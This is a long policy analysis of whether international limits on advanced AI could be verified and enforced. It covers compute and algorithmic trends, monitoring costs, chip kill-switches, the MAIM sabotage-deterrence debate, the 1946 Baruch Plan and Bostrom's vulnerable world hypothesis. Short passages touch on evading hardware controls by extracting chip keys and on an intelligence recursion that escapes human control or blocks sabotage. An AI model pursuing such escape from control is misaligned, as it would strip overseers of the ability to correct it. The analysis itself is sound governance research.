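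Gan's growth rate is reasonable by recent standards. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says the computing power used to train the leading models has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. Total chip capacity has grown more slowly. *Our latest work*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reported in November 2026 that it had grown 2.6-fold in a year, or doubled about every nine months. But the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, because newer chips are better suited to that work. If agents do most of the research in a secret project, the growth in agent capacity may be the better guide to how quickly the window shrinks.

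### The arithmetic of better methods

Better methods also help projects that have far fewer chips than the leader. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. If the leader pauses and a secret project has a fraction *f* of its compute, the project draws level after

8 × log₂(1/f) months.

With 10% of the leader's compute it needs about 27 months, and with 1% about 53. Carlsmith uses this estimate to argue that difficulties in restricting research could be fatal to a pause lasting decades. The 2024 estimate was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from five to 14 months:

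| Compute needed halves every | Project with 10% of the leader's compute | Project with 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 17 months | 33 months |
| 8 months | 27 months | 53 months |
| 14 months | 47 months | 93 months |

These figures are for a project whose stock of chips stays the same. If the stock doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, the 27 months would shrink to 11 and the 53 to 23.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in China's Inner Mongolia region, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. At the 2024 rate of progress, a project with 7% of a paused leader's compute would need about 31 months to catch up.

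Carlsmith suggests that an agreement could tighten its limits on compute over time to offset improvements in methods. The draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations would have to halve every eight months to stay equally strict. After 53 months it would be about 10²² operations, which an unmonitored group of 16 H100 chips could perform in about two weeks.

Such groups will also become cheaper. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* estimates that the price of computing power falls about 30% a year. At that rate, computing power that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $84,000 in 2030. A limit that kept tightening would eventually have to cover equipment that small businesses could afford.

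### What falling prices show

Prices have recently fallen much faster than the 2024 estimate might suggest. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

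*The Price of Progress* (2025) lists other, earlier estimates that range from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to a thousandfold at some levels of performance.

None of these figures can simply replace the eight months in the formula, because they measure the price of running a finished model and the formula concerns the computing needed to train one. Prices also include profit. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest this is because companies can briefly charge a premium before competitors catch up.

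The cost of running AI models still matters to an agreement. As permitted models became cheaper to run, a secret project could use them as researchers and get more work out of the same hidden chips. Any copy of a dangerous model trained before the limit began would also become easier to hide and use. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best downloadable models that run on a single consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the leading models.

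### Would methods keep improving during a pause?

Researchers measured all these trends while companies were spending heavily on AI, and a pause would end much of that spending. Carlsmith expects progress to slow if fewer people work on making AI more capable and those people have less compute for experiments. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls the growth of computing power the key to AI progress. If new methods depend on large experiments, restrictions on chips would slow research even where inspectors could not see it.

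A secret project would also have less to copy. Companies often train small, cheap models on the answers of large ones, so part of the recent fall in prices depends on the leading models continuing to improve. If progress in methods fell to a quarter of the 2024 rate, a project with 10% of the leader's compute would need almost nine years to catch up.

Progress could also speed up. If AI systems took over the research and the compute needed halved every two months, the same project would need only seven months. If an agreement allowed such systems to keep working on general methods, progress could become faster than it was before the pause.

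These calculations assume steady improvement. A single discovery, such as a method that learned as efficiently as a human brain, could shorten the timeline by years. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that breakthroughs that need far less compute than the leaders use have been rare, and sees no reason for them to become common under the plan. If that is right, a sudden breakthrough is unlikely in any one year but more likely over several decades.

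### When would phones and laptops matter?

Inspectors can ignore ordinary computers for now. Plan A estimates that training one leading model would require linking 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. Astral Codex Ten argues that even the Chinese government could not do that in secret. It would also be very difficult technically, because ordinary devices have little memory and slow connections. The largest successful training run spread over many locations was only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and it used specialised AI chips.

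Plan A calls for action if production of consumer devices seems likely to reach about twice its current level. At present growth rates, that would happen in the mid-2030s, though an AI-driven economic boom could make it happen sooner. Governments could then issue a limited number of tradable production permits, require manufacturers to redesign chips so that the chips cannot train AI, or both. People could keep the devices they already had.

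Monitoring also depends on how much compute training requires, not only on how many devices are produced. If the compute needed to train today's leading model fell a hundredfold, as it would in 53 months at the 2024 rate, the required share of devices would fall from 5–10% to 0.05–0.1%. Criminals already control large networks of computers without the owners' knowledge, so a network of that size would be much easier to hide. Training a model this way would still be very inefficient, but governments planning for a long pause should track both the number of ordinary devices and how much useful training they can do.

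### Can monitoring keep up?

Technology can also make monitoring cheaper, and Gan's model can be used to calculate how fast its cost would have to fall. For the 36-month pause to last until its approaching end protects it, the cost would have to fall by about 17% a year. A five-year pause would need a fall of about 31% a year, leaving the cost at roughly a sixth of its starting level. In the long run the window halves every year, so the cost would have to halve every year too.

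Some of the work could easily become cheaper that quickly. AI can read code, compare shipping records and search satellite pictures, and the price of running AI has been falling by much more than half each year. But other costs, such as guarding equipment, visiting sites and having officials investigate alarms, would fall slowly if at all. Suppose reading and searching make up half the cost and soon become almost free, while the other half stays the same. Monitoring would then cost about half as much, which in Gan's example would keep an agreement going for only about three years.

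Building controls into chips could avoid some of the trade-off between transparency and security, which cheaper sensors would not ease. A chip might report roughly where it is without revealing what it is computing. Such controls would become more useful as chip stocks grew. If stocks double every six months, three quarters of all chips are less than a year old, so a rule that covered only new chips would soon reach most of them. However, a cheat might extract the secret key that identifies a chip and make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Old chips without such controls would become a smaller share of the total, but they could do as much computing as before.

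Faster responses help too. In Gan's example, the agreement ends about four months sooner for each month the leader needs to restart. Plan A aims eventually to let either government halt the chips in the other's data centres, though the technology might not be ready in time, according to Astral Codex Ten. Such a switch would stop a breakout at a declared site almost at once, but not one at a hidden site.

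Better defences would also help by making a breakout less valuable. If governments used permitted AI to secure their computer networks and prepare for engineered diseases, a rival with a temporary lead would have fewer ways to exploit it. In Gan's example, reducing T from 3.2 to 2.8 cuts the critical window from 6.89 months to 3.3, which is enough to keep the 36-month agreement going. If T fell below 2.5, neither country would want to break out, so the limit would be self-enforcing.

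Defences would have to improve faster than the threats, though. Carlsmith warns that biological dangers may grow during a slowdown as AI spreads the relevant skills, and that defences may not keep pace. The defenders could also use only permitted AI, while a cheat would be using something stronger. Their defences might hold against a cheat who was a few months ahead, but would be less likely to hold against one who had built a superintelligence.

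## Could the threat of sabotage replace inspection?

A government that cannot inspect a rival's AI project may still be able to wreck it. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, built a strategy on this idea with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They predicted that if one great power tried to build superintelligence for itself, another would sabotage the project, with cyberattacks at first and missile strikes on data centres if necessary. Because every government would expect this, none would try. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

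If they are right, rivals could keep a limit on superintelligence without a treaty or inspectors. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates this forecast from the advice that goes with it, which is that governments should work to make the arrangement more stable. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

### What the threat requires

A rival has to get through four steps, and most of them depend on knowing what the other side is doing.

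| The rival has to | What somebody must find out | Who could find out |
|---|---|---|
| See the project | Where the data centres are and who works on them | Satellites, spies, hackers |
| Judge it dangerous | What the computers are doing and how close the project is to success | Hackers and informants, or inspectors if the host admits them |
| Be able to disable it | Which machines matter and where the spare copies are | Spies and military planners |
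| Convince the developer that it will | What the rival can do and how far it would go | The developer's own intelligence agencies |

If each step has a 90% chance of succeeding, the threat works about 66% of the time. Whether that is enough depends on how much a country loses when its project is sabotaged. By the same reasoning as for inspections, the threat deters a breakout if its chance of working is at least (T − C)/(T − M), where M is the payoff to a country whose project has been disabled.

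The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr objected that a country loses about as much by halting its programme as by having a rival destroy it. If so, M equals C and the required probability is 100%. Fred Iklé had earlier made the same complaint about punishments that only restore the balance. If the country also loses an investment worth 0.5, M is 2.5, and the required probability is 80% when T is 5 and almost 99% when T is 41.

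Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM can be useful even against a government that refuses to be deterred. Sabotage would slow that government's project and force it to spend money on protection instead of research. If the threats applied mainly to the riskiest methods, the government might choose safer ones. This answer is reasonable, but much then depends on how well the sabotage works.

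*Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, whose researchers later drafted the AI treaty, doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. If somebody corrupts a model's training, developers can return to a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. AI chips would be easier to replace than centrifuges if factories were still making them quickly. A country whose stock of chips was doubling every six months would replace a loss of 11% within a month and a loss of 90% in under six months, if its supply continued undisturbed. An attacker that wanted a longer delay would have to strike repeatedly or cut off the supply of chips, which Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could do for months or years.

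Delaney puts the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months at about 25%. This comes from multiplying three guesses about a case in which the United States leads:

- There is a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone builds superintelligence.
- If it does, there is a 60% chance that it will attack hard enough to cause the delay.
- If it attacks, there is a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

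Delaney acknowledges that the guesses are not fully independent, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, under which neither nuclear superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. That threat requires little knowledge of the other side's laboratories. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford argues that nuclear deterrence succeeds partly because a nuclear attack is unmistakable. The victim can also retaliate afterwards from surviving submarines.

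A rival has to sabotage the project before it finishes, because the new superintelligence may be able to block any later attempt. The threat therefore expires when the rival most needs it.

Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM needs AI projects to be vulnerable to attack, whereas Cold War stability came from weapons that could survive a first strike. A government that moved its data centres underground might only want to protect them, but its rivals could see this as preparation for a breakout. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise against protection that would look like a drastic escalation. For people who favour MAIM, Delaney suggests building data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and stopping short of the strictest computer security, so that rivals can see what is happening.

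If a company's security is weak enough for spies to read its files and judge its progress, they can also steal its methods. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), notes that American AI is spread over many sites and several private companies, so making all of it vulnerable enough to reassure China would be difficult physically and politically.

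Hendrycks and Khoja say the nuclear comparison was only a teaching aid. They argue that MAIM works by preemption, like the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme, so it needs neither retaliation nor proof of who carried out an attack. But inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium after the bombing. A government that bombed a data centre would face a similar problem, because the victim would have good reason to hide its remaining chips and copies of its models.

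Their claim about proof also fits badly with their proposal that governments start with mild sabotage and escalate gradually. The early attacks are meant to warn the developer that it has crossed a line, but they can do so only if the developer realises that a rival caused the damage, rather than a software fault or a criminal gang.

### Where is the line?

Hendrycks and Khoja's main example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AIs develop the next generation of AI without human researchers. They think this is the most likely way for one country to become dominant, and that it could also lead to a loss of human control.

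MIRI objects that companies will approach full automation of AI research gradually. A company whose AI does 90% of its research one month and 95% the next has not crossed that line, though it may be almost as dangerous as one that has. Ordinary improvements in programming ability also help with AI research, so a project can approach the line without aiming at it.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that red lines need not be precise. American generals have suggested that they might respond to a severe enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how severe it would have to be, yet no rival has shut down the American power grid. But everyone would notice if the grid went down, while a foreign government might not notice that a company had replaced its last human researchers.

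Even a correct warning may come too late. The MIRI essay notes that some people expect a recursion to move too fast for rivals to react, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give it months or years. Escalating gradually makes war less likely, but it uses up the time available to respond. If the recursion takes six months, a rival that notices after two months, deliberates for one, and then spends six weeks on cyberattacks and another six on covert sabotage will be ready to launch missiles just as the project finishes.

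Rivals could also misread what they see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of a Chinese purchase of chips for a national cloud service, which American officials might mistake for a bid for superintelligence. Rivals could also miss a better method that needs few chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that had cost much less to develop than its American competitors. West Point's Modern War Institute questions the assumption that great powers will know how far their rivals have progressed.

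The original strategy proposed using the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a government cannot credibly threaten to punish something it needs inspections to see. It could threaten other targets until the rival let inspectors in, but that would be closer to blackmail. MIRI would prefer to draw the line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which are both easier to see and to attack. But the world would then have to wait for some of the benefits of advanced AI. An earlier line would bring MAIM close to the draft treaty, which also starts by counting chips.

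### A monitored limit without inspectors

MAIM is a monitored limit in which intelligence agencies replace the inspectors and armed forces enforce it. A self-enforcing limit would survive if everyone stopped watching, but MAIM would not, because a government that knew its rivals had stopped spying could build superintelligence without fear of sabotage. MAIM resembles a self-enforcing limit only in that nobody has to sign anything and each government acts in its own interest.

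MAIM's supporters largely accept that spying will not be enough. Hendrycks and Khoja now present it as a way to hold off a dangerous race for some years, until governments can move to a more verifiable system. They also say its more stable forms include verification. Delaney thinks its long-term stability "depends crucially on verification", since each side would otherwise be tempted to defect first. The threat of sabotage might persuade governments to accept inspectors, but it could not replace inspection for long.

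### Would it start a war?

In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments fight when a bargain would leave both better off. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies one of his answers to superintelligence. Suppose a country can get 50% of what it is disputing today, but expects only 10% once its rival has superintelligence. War now would leave it with 40% after its losses. It would accept a guarantee of 40% instead of fighting, but the rival would have no reason to honour the guarantee once it was much stronger.

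A government that feared domination by a rival might attack on weak evidence. Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of stopping the rival's project and a 5% chance of causing a war as bad as being dominated. If *q* is the chance that the project would otherwise lead to domination, attacking is worthwhile when 0.5*q* is more than 0.05, which means *q* is more than 10%. A government that attacked as soon as *q* reached that level would be wrong nine times out of ten. If the chance of war were 20%, it would wait until *q* reached 40%. The fear of domination that makes the threat of sabotage believable therefore also makes mistaken attacks more likely.

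Each side may also fear that the other is about to attack. The AI Frontiers commentary describes a spiral in which a government close to superintelligence expects sabotage and strikes first to prevent it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that races to superintelligence create these dangers with or without MAIM, and that clear warnings and gradual escalation would reduce them. They are right that a frightened government could attack without MAIM, but under MAIM both sides would prepare such attacks and leave themselves open to them, which could make a crisis harder to calm.

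Attacks may also be less likely than either side of this argument assumes. Mueller points out that China might be content to let the Americans develop advanced AI first and then copy them. Small attacks that a government could deny would probably do limited damage, and large ones would risk a response from a nuclear power. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines when governments might take that risk. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, finds that war is unlikely, and that a country is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on artificial general intelligence than to prevent somebody else's, which is the kind of attack MAIM relies on.

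Fearon, writing in the same collection as Mueller, doubts that AI would shift power between nuclear states as much as the theory of MAIM requires. An attacker could never test a plan to destroy all of a rival's submarines and mobile missiles at once, and a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled in by ship. If Fearon is right, T is smaller than many people fear and states have less reason to attack. But leaders act on what they believe, and, as Mueller says, some may believe the danger is much greater.

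### Restraint and resilience

Two proposals from February 2026 try to make preventive attacks less tempting. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use superior AI to threaten their survival. A promise is easy to make now, but the penalties for breaking it may not deter a country that has become overwhelmingly powerful. The country's leaders, or their aims, may also have changed by then.

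Patell and Guest consider public promises that would be embarrassing to break, and stronger measures that would remove the option of domination. For example, developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how an AI behaves. A rival that was certain America would soon be dominant would be hard to reassure, but a less certain rival might need only modest reassurance. If it saw an even chance that dominance is possible, an even chance that America would then achieve it, and an even chance that America would abuse it, the overall danger would be 12.5%, just above the 10% that justified an attack in the example. Reducing the chance of abuse to 20% would lower the overall danger to 5%, which could prevent a war. The rival would still want to check which rules the AI actually followed.

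Under Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, both countries would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also gather better intelligence, keep up in AI development, and make its society and AI industry harder to damage. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small and uneven steps, with no single moment when a country could gain total dominance. On this view, terrorists and malfunctioning AI are the more pressing dangers, and bombing a rival's data centres would do little to reduce either.

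The RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilience, and say explicitly that they are not trying to slow AI down. These plans may lower the risk of war, but they do not limit AI. Mazarr's advice to hide and disperse AI facilities could even make a later limit harder to verify. The plans are also less convincing if progress is sudden, because nobody could build the necessary defences in a few months.

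### Building the threat into an agreement

Instead of relying on the threat of missile strikes, an agreement could let each government shut down the other's data centres remotely. In one design, either government can send a signal that stops the other's chips, a goal Plan A sets for later. In another, the chips run only as long as both governments keep renewing their permission. The second design is safer if the host country blocks signals, because the chips stop when the renewals stop arriving, but a broken connection would also stop them.

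A switch is a more believable threat than a missile because using it kills nobody and the other side can reverse it. A government would therefore use it on weaker evidence. Mistaken shutdowns would do less harm than mistaken missile strikes but would probably happen more often. In a crisis over Taiwan, for example, either side might also switch off computers that the other's banks and hospitals relied on. To prevent this, governments might agree to fit switches only at sites used for training.

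Multi-sovereign deterrence gives several states the power to halt a facility. The outcome depends heavily on how many of them must agree. In a hypothetical group of ten states, each has a 5% chance of wrongly voting to stop a harmless project and a 60% chance of voting to stop a dangerous one.

| Votes needed to halt | Chance of stopping a harmless project | Chance of stopping a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
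| 1 of 10 | 40% | Over 99% |
| 3 of 10 | 1% | 99% |
| 8 of 10 | Almost none | 17% |

A threshold of three members looks best here, and it would prevent one powerful member from protecting a violator, as Russia did for Syria at the UN. But the calculation assumes that members decide independently. Three close allies could use the rule to shut down a competitor whenever they liked. A threshold high enough to prevent this might also let a dangerous project continue.

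Any of these switches would still require inspectors to check that it was installed and working on every declared chip, and that there were no large groups of undeclared chips. If a government expelled the inspectors and removed the switches, other governments would again have to choose between attacking the site and letting the project finish.

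## Who would police others' tools, and how far would policing reach?

In March 1946 five advisers to the US State Department concluded that inspectors could not stop governments from using atomic power plants to make bombs. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) found "no prospect of security" in a ban that relied on inspection alone. The advisers were Robert Oppenheimer, three industrial executives and David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley's public power agency. Historians usually call the report *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee that commissioned it.

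The main difficulty was the overlap between peaceful and military work. Inspectors at a nationally owned plant would have to judge what its owner meant to do with the product. A single uranium enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check the staff as well as the instruments. They would also need to know as much as the people they were checking, but few able scientists would want a career spent looking for bad faith. The inspectorate would fall behind unless it did its own research, because nobody can look for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of. Each government's suspicion of the others would also give it a reason to start a secret programme.

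The advisers therefore wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own and run the dangerous operations. It would mine all the uranium, run the plants that made bomb material and do all research on atomic explosives. Governments and companies could still do medical research and run some kinds of reactor under licence. Any uranium mine or enrichment plant outside the Authority would be illegal whatever its stated purpose, so nobody would need to guess at its owner's motives.

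Some of the advisers' technical assumptions were wrong. They thought the Authority could "denature" nuclear fuel so that it was hard to use in bombs, which is not really possible. By the 1950s uranium had also proved too common for anyone to control every mine (Summerscales 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*). The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects plants that governments own, an approach the advisers thought would fail. It has done better than they expected at catching secret work. But North Korea expelled the inspectors and kept the plutonium, which shows why the advisers cared about ownership.

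### Punishment and the veto

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the Authority but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Baruch worried that a long debate would use up the time available to respond, because a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

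Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would stop making bombs only once the controls and punishments were working. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that the plan began with a survey of Soviet raw materials. The Americans could have learned what the Soviet Union had and then walked away. The Soviet counterproposal put a ban before controls, required all bombs to be destroyed within three months, and kept the veto.

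Removing the veto would have gained the United States little. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, noted that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, even by going to war, without the Security Council's permission. Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles* added that a country willing to commit a major violation would probably refuse punishment too. But the veto was the Soviet Union's main protection in a Security Council where the United States had more friends.

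In December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan's adoption, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

Baruch's terms made it easier for Stalin to refuse, but a milder plan would probably have failed too. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb, and his diplomat Andrei Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that Stalin and his foreign minister did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, finds that neither side showed any inclination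 to change its position in the six months after Baruch's speech. The Soviet physicist D. V. Skobeltsyn warned that an international controller would in reality probably be American, an objection that would have applied to almost any version of the plan.

### Joy and Kurzweil

In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an April 2000 essay in *Wired*, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, treated the 1946 plan as a model for giving up dangerous technologies by agreement. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Nuclear weapons need large facilities and rare materials, but Joy thought individuals or small groups might one day do comparable harm with these newer technologies, using little more than knowledge.

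Joy wanted humanity to give up the most dangerous lines of research. Enforcing this would take verification like that proposed for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale. He accepted that this would conflict with privacy and trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt a strict ethical code and to report colleagues who broke it.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had helped prompt the essay, gave his fullest answer in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argued that progress in these fields comes from thousands of small, mostly useful steps, so only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop it. He thought even that would probably fail, because the research would go underground, where the least responsible people would do it and the experts needed for defence would not have access to it. Kurzweil did support giving up some specific technologies, such as machines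 that can copy themselves in the natural environment.

The two men agreed more than this suggests. In October 2005 they wrote a joint article in *The New York Times* criticising the US government for publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. A rule against publishing one genome affects a few laboratories and journals, while a ban on genetic engineering would affect a large part of medicine and farming. Kurzweil is right that broader bans need more policing, but even a narrow ban can need a lot of policing if anybody could break it at home.

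### Easy nukes

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if physics had allowed anyone to set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Physicists could not have known before doing the research that bombs would be harder to make than that. With such "easy nukes", a tiny minority of murderous people could destroy city after city.

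The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

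- Governments cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve problems that need every major country to cooperate.
- People's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Better policing would deal with easy nukes but do less about Bostrom's "safe first strike", in which a great power has a devastating weapon and an incentive to use it before its rival does. That danger is more like the race for a decisive advantage, and addressing it would take stronger global governance.

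Bostrom illustrates what "extremely effective preventive policing" might involve by describing a world where everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones. Computers analyze the recordings and alert officers to anything suspicious. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world output.

Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim that it is true or recommend introducing the tags. He treats the hypothesis as one reason for more surveillance and global governance, to be weighed against other considerations, including the danger that both could help a tyranny to last. His more immediate suggestions are modest, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that laboratories would not need their own machines.

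Critics have attacked different parts of Bostrom's argument. The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2018 that a world government could make a fatal mistake with no rival left to take its place. In "The Fragile World Hypothesis" (2020), David Manheim argued that civilisation might instead collapse because its systems have become too complex and interdependent, in which case watching inventors would not help much. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, in "Democratising Risk" (2021), questioned why Bostrom considers restraining dangerous technologies so much less feasible than watching the whole world. Their objection is strongest while a technology still needs rare equipment, since it is too late to restrain the research once people know how to make nuclear weapons in a kitchen.

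### The smallest facility that could do the harm

How many people the police have to watch depends on the smallest facility that could do the harm. Barnard and colleagues recognised this in 1946. Their plan relied on uranium being indispensable, and they said control would be "vastly more difficult" if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron.

Suppose a single success would be a catastrophe, and the world wants to keep the yearly chance of one below about 1%. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

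| Smallest facility needed | How many could be misused | Yearly chance that each is | Attempts per year | Share the police must stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chip factory | 20 | 1 in 100 | 0.2 | 95% |
| A well-equipped laboratory | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 99% |
| A kitchen | 8 billion people | 1 in 10 million | 800 | 99.999% |

If only 20 factories could make a dangerous technology, inspectors could live at them, and few other people would notice. If 100,000 laboratories could make it, governments could license the owners, track certain supplies and make surprise visits. But if people could make it in a kitchen, occasional visits would be useless and the police would have to watch everyone all the time. Even if their computers wrongly flagged only one in a million of the world's 8 billion people each day, there would be 8,000 false alarms, compared with about two real attempts.

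Even when equipment is cheap, policing can be limited to a small group if few people have the skill to misuse it. If only a few thousand people knew how to do harm with kitchen equipment, the police could watch them and leave everyone else alone. That stops working once the instructions are easy to follow or an AI can supply the skill.

Governments also have some control over how small the facility can be. If Bostrom's monitored companies made all synthetic DNA, for example, someone with bad intentions would need to deceive one of them or build a synthesiser. If every laboratory buys its own machine, enforcing the same limit takes far more inspectors. It is easier to keep a dangerous tool in a few places from the start than to collect it from thousands of owners later.

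### Xanax and cocaine

Advanced AI still needs large facilities, so Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and contributed to Plan A, denies that chip rules would create a surveillance state. Plan A would require chip factories, their customers and data centres to register with the government and admit inspectors. In July 2026 Alexander compared this to American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies must register and submit to inspections, and pharmacists enter each sale in a database that doctors can consult. Patients and doctors face paperwork and occasional shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax costs only about $14.

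Alexander contrasts this with the ban on cocaine, which led to unannounced police raids, street searches and powerful drug cartels. He expects chip rules to resemble the controls on Xanax, and to be easier to enforce because chip factories are fewer and belong to larger companies. He guesses that the rules would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden to the 95th.

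The comparison holds as long as chip factories and data centres remain the smallest facilities that matter. Methamphetamine shows what happens when small-scale production matters too. People can make it at home from pseudoephedrine, an ingredient of ordinary cold medicine. Since 2006 American shops have had to keep such medicine behind the counter, check each buyer's identity and record the sale. The number of home laboratories fell at first, but Mexican producers supplied the market instead, so the drug remained widely available. The rule was aimed at a small number of illegal laboratories, but it affected everyone who bought the medicine.

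Alexander accepts that Plan A would restrict some freedoms. It might limit consumer devices, and it would stop companies from training new open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. But he thinks critics overlook how much monitoring people already accept. In January 2026, as part of a policy on chip sales to China, the Trump administration required chipmakers to identify their customers and to have an outside laboratory test certain chips. AI companies already review worrying chatbot conversations, and Plan A would end this for consumers by stopping the companies from keeping the data.

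Carlsmith in effect answered part of this argument four months earlier. He finds the monitoring needed for chips at least somewhat frightening, and the monitoring needed for research much more so. To be highly confident that nobody was secretly improving AI methods, even within one country, a government would need surveillance he calls "extremely scary in itself". He is more optimistic about domestic laws, and notes that governments already ban some research on dangerous pathogens. But such laws would not stop a rival government's secret programme.

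Alexander and Carlsmith mostly discuss different limits. Plan A leaves research open, so its inspectors would deal mainly with industry. The draft treaty bans research, so its inspectors would also have to watch the people with the skills to break the ban. Their monitoring would reach into offices and perhaps homes, though it would fall far short of covering everyone. Plan A avoids this at first, but if better methods eventually made ordinary computers dangerous, governments would have to police many more people, so the plan is meant to finish before then.

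### When the police hold the power

Anyone strong enough to stop every other party from building a decisive technology may gain a decisive advantage themselves. The 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy had this problem. Its proposed Authority was supposed to know more about atomic energy than anyone else, so that it could recognise new dangers, and only the Authority could study atomic explosives. An official who took control of it would have had the world's best bomb designers and the plants to supply them.

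Barnard and colleagues offered several protections. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries so that no country would be far ahead if the system collapsed. It would leave safe activities to others. Before inspecting a suspicious site where it had no right of access, it would have to present its evidence to a body such as the International Court. The first protection relies on latency, because every major country would have a plant it could seize. This would have reassured governments about one another, but it would also have given each a quicker way to break out.

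National regulators usually avoid this danger because they don't make what they regulate. The Federal Aviation Administration, in Carlsmith's example, can ground an unsafe aircraft without building any. He thinks this separation is harder to maintain between rival countries, because there is no neutral body to act as judge, and the United States would expect any Chinese inspectors to pass on what they learned about an American AI. Everyone could instead share their methods, merge their projects into one, or let a dominant country impose the rules, though the last two options worry Carlsmith most.

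Leaving AI alone would not necessarily spread power more widely. Alexander fears that one company might win the race and then merge with its government or overthrow it. Plan A's designers predict that, under their plan, about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter as much computing power as the leader by 2035. Alexander is less confident. A government could adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power, such as the ban on new open-weight models, and drop the requirement to publish research, which is meant to spread power.

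AI could also make police power harder to resist. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees, or about one for every 180 people, as well as a network of informants. A surveillance state on that scale needs the cooperation of many people, and some may refuse orders or leak secrets. If AI did most of the watching, a much smaller group could run the system.

Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, setting expiry dates for their powers, and requiring them to be open about their work. He offers these as ways to reduce the danger but does not claim they would remove it.

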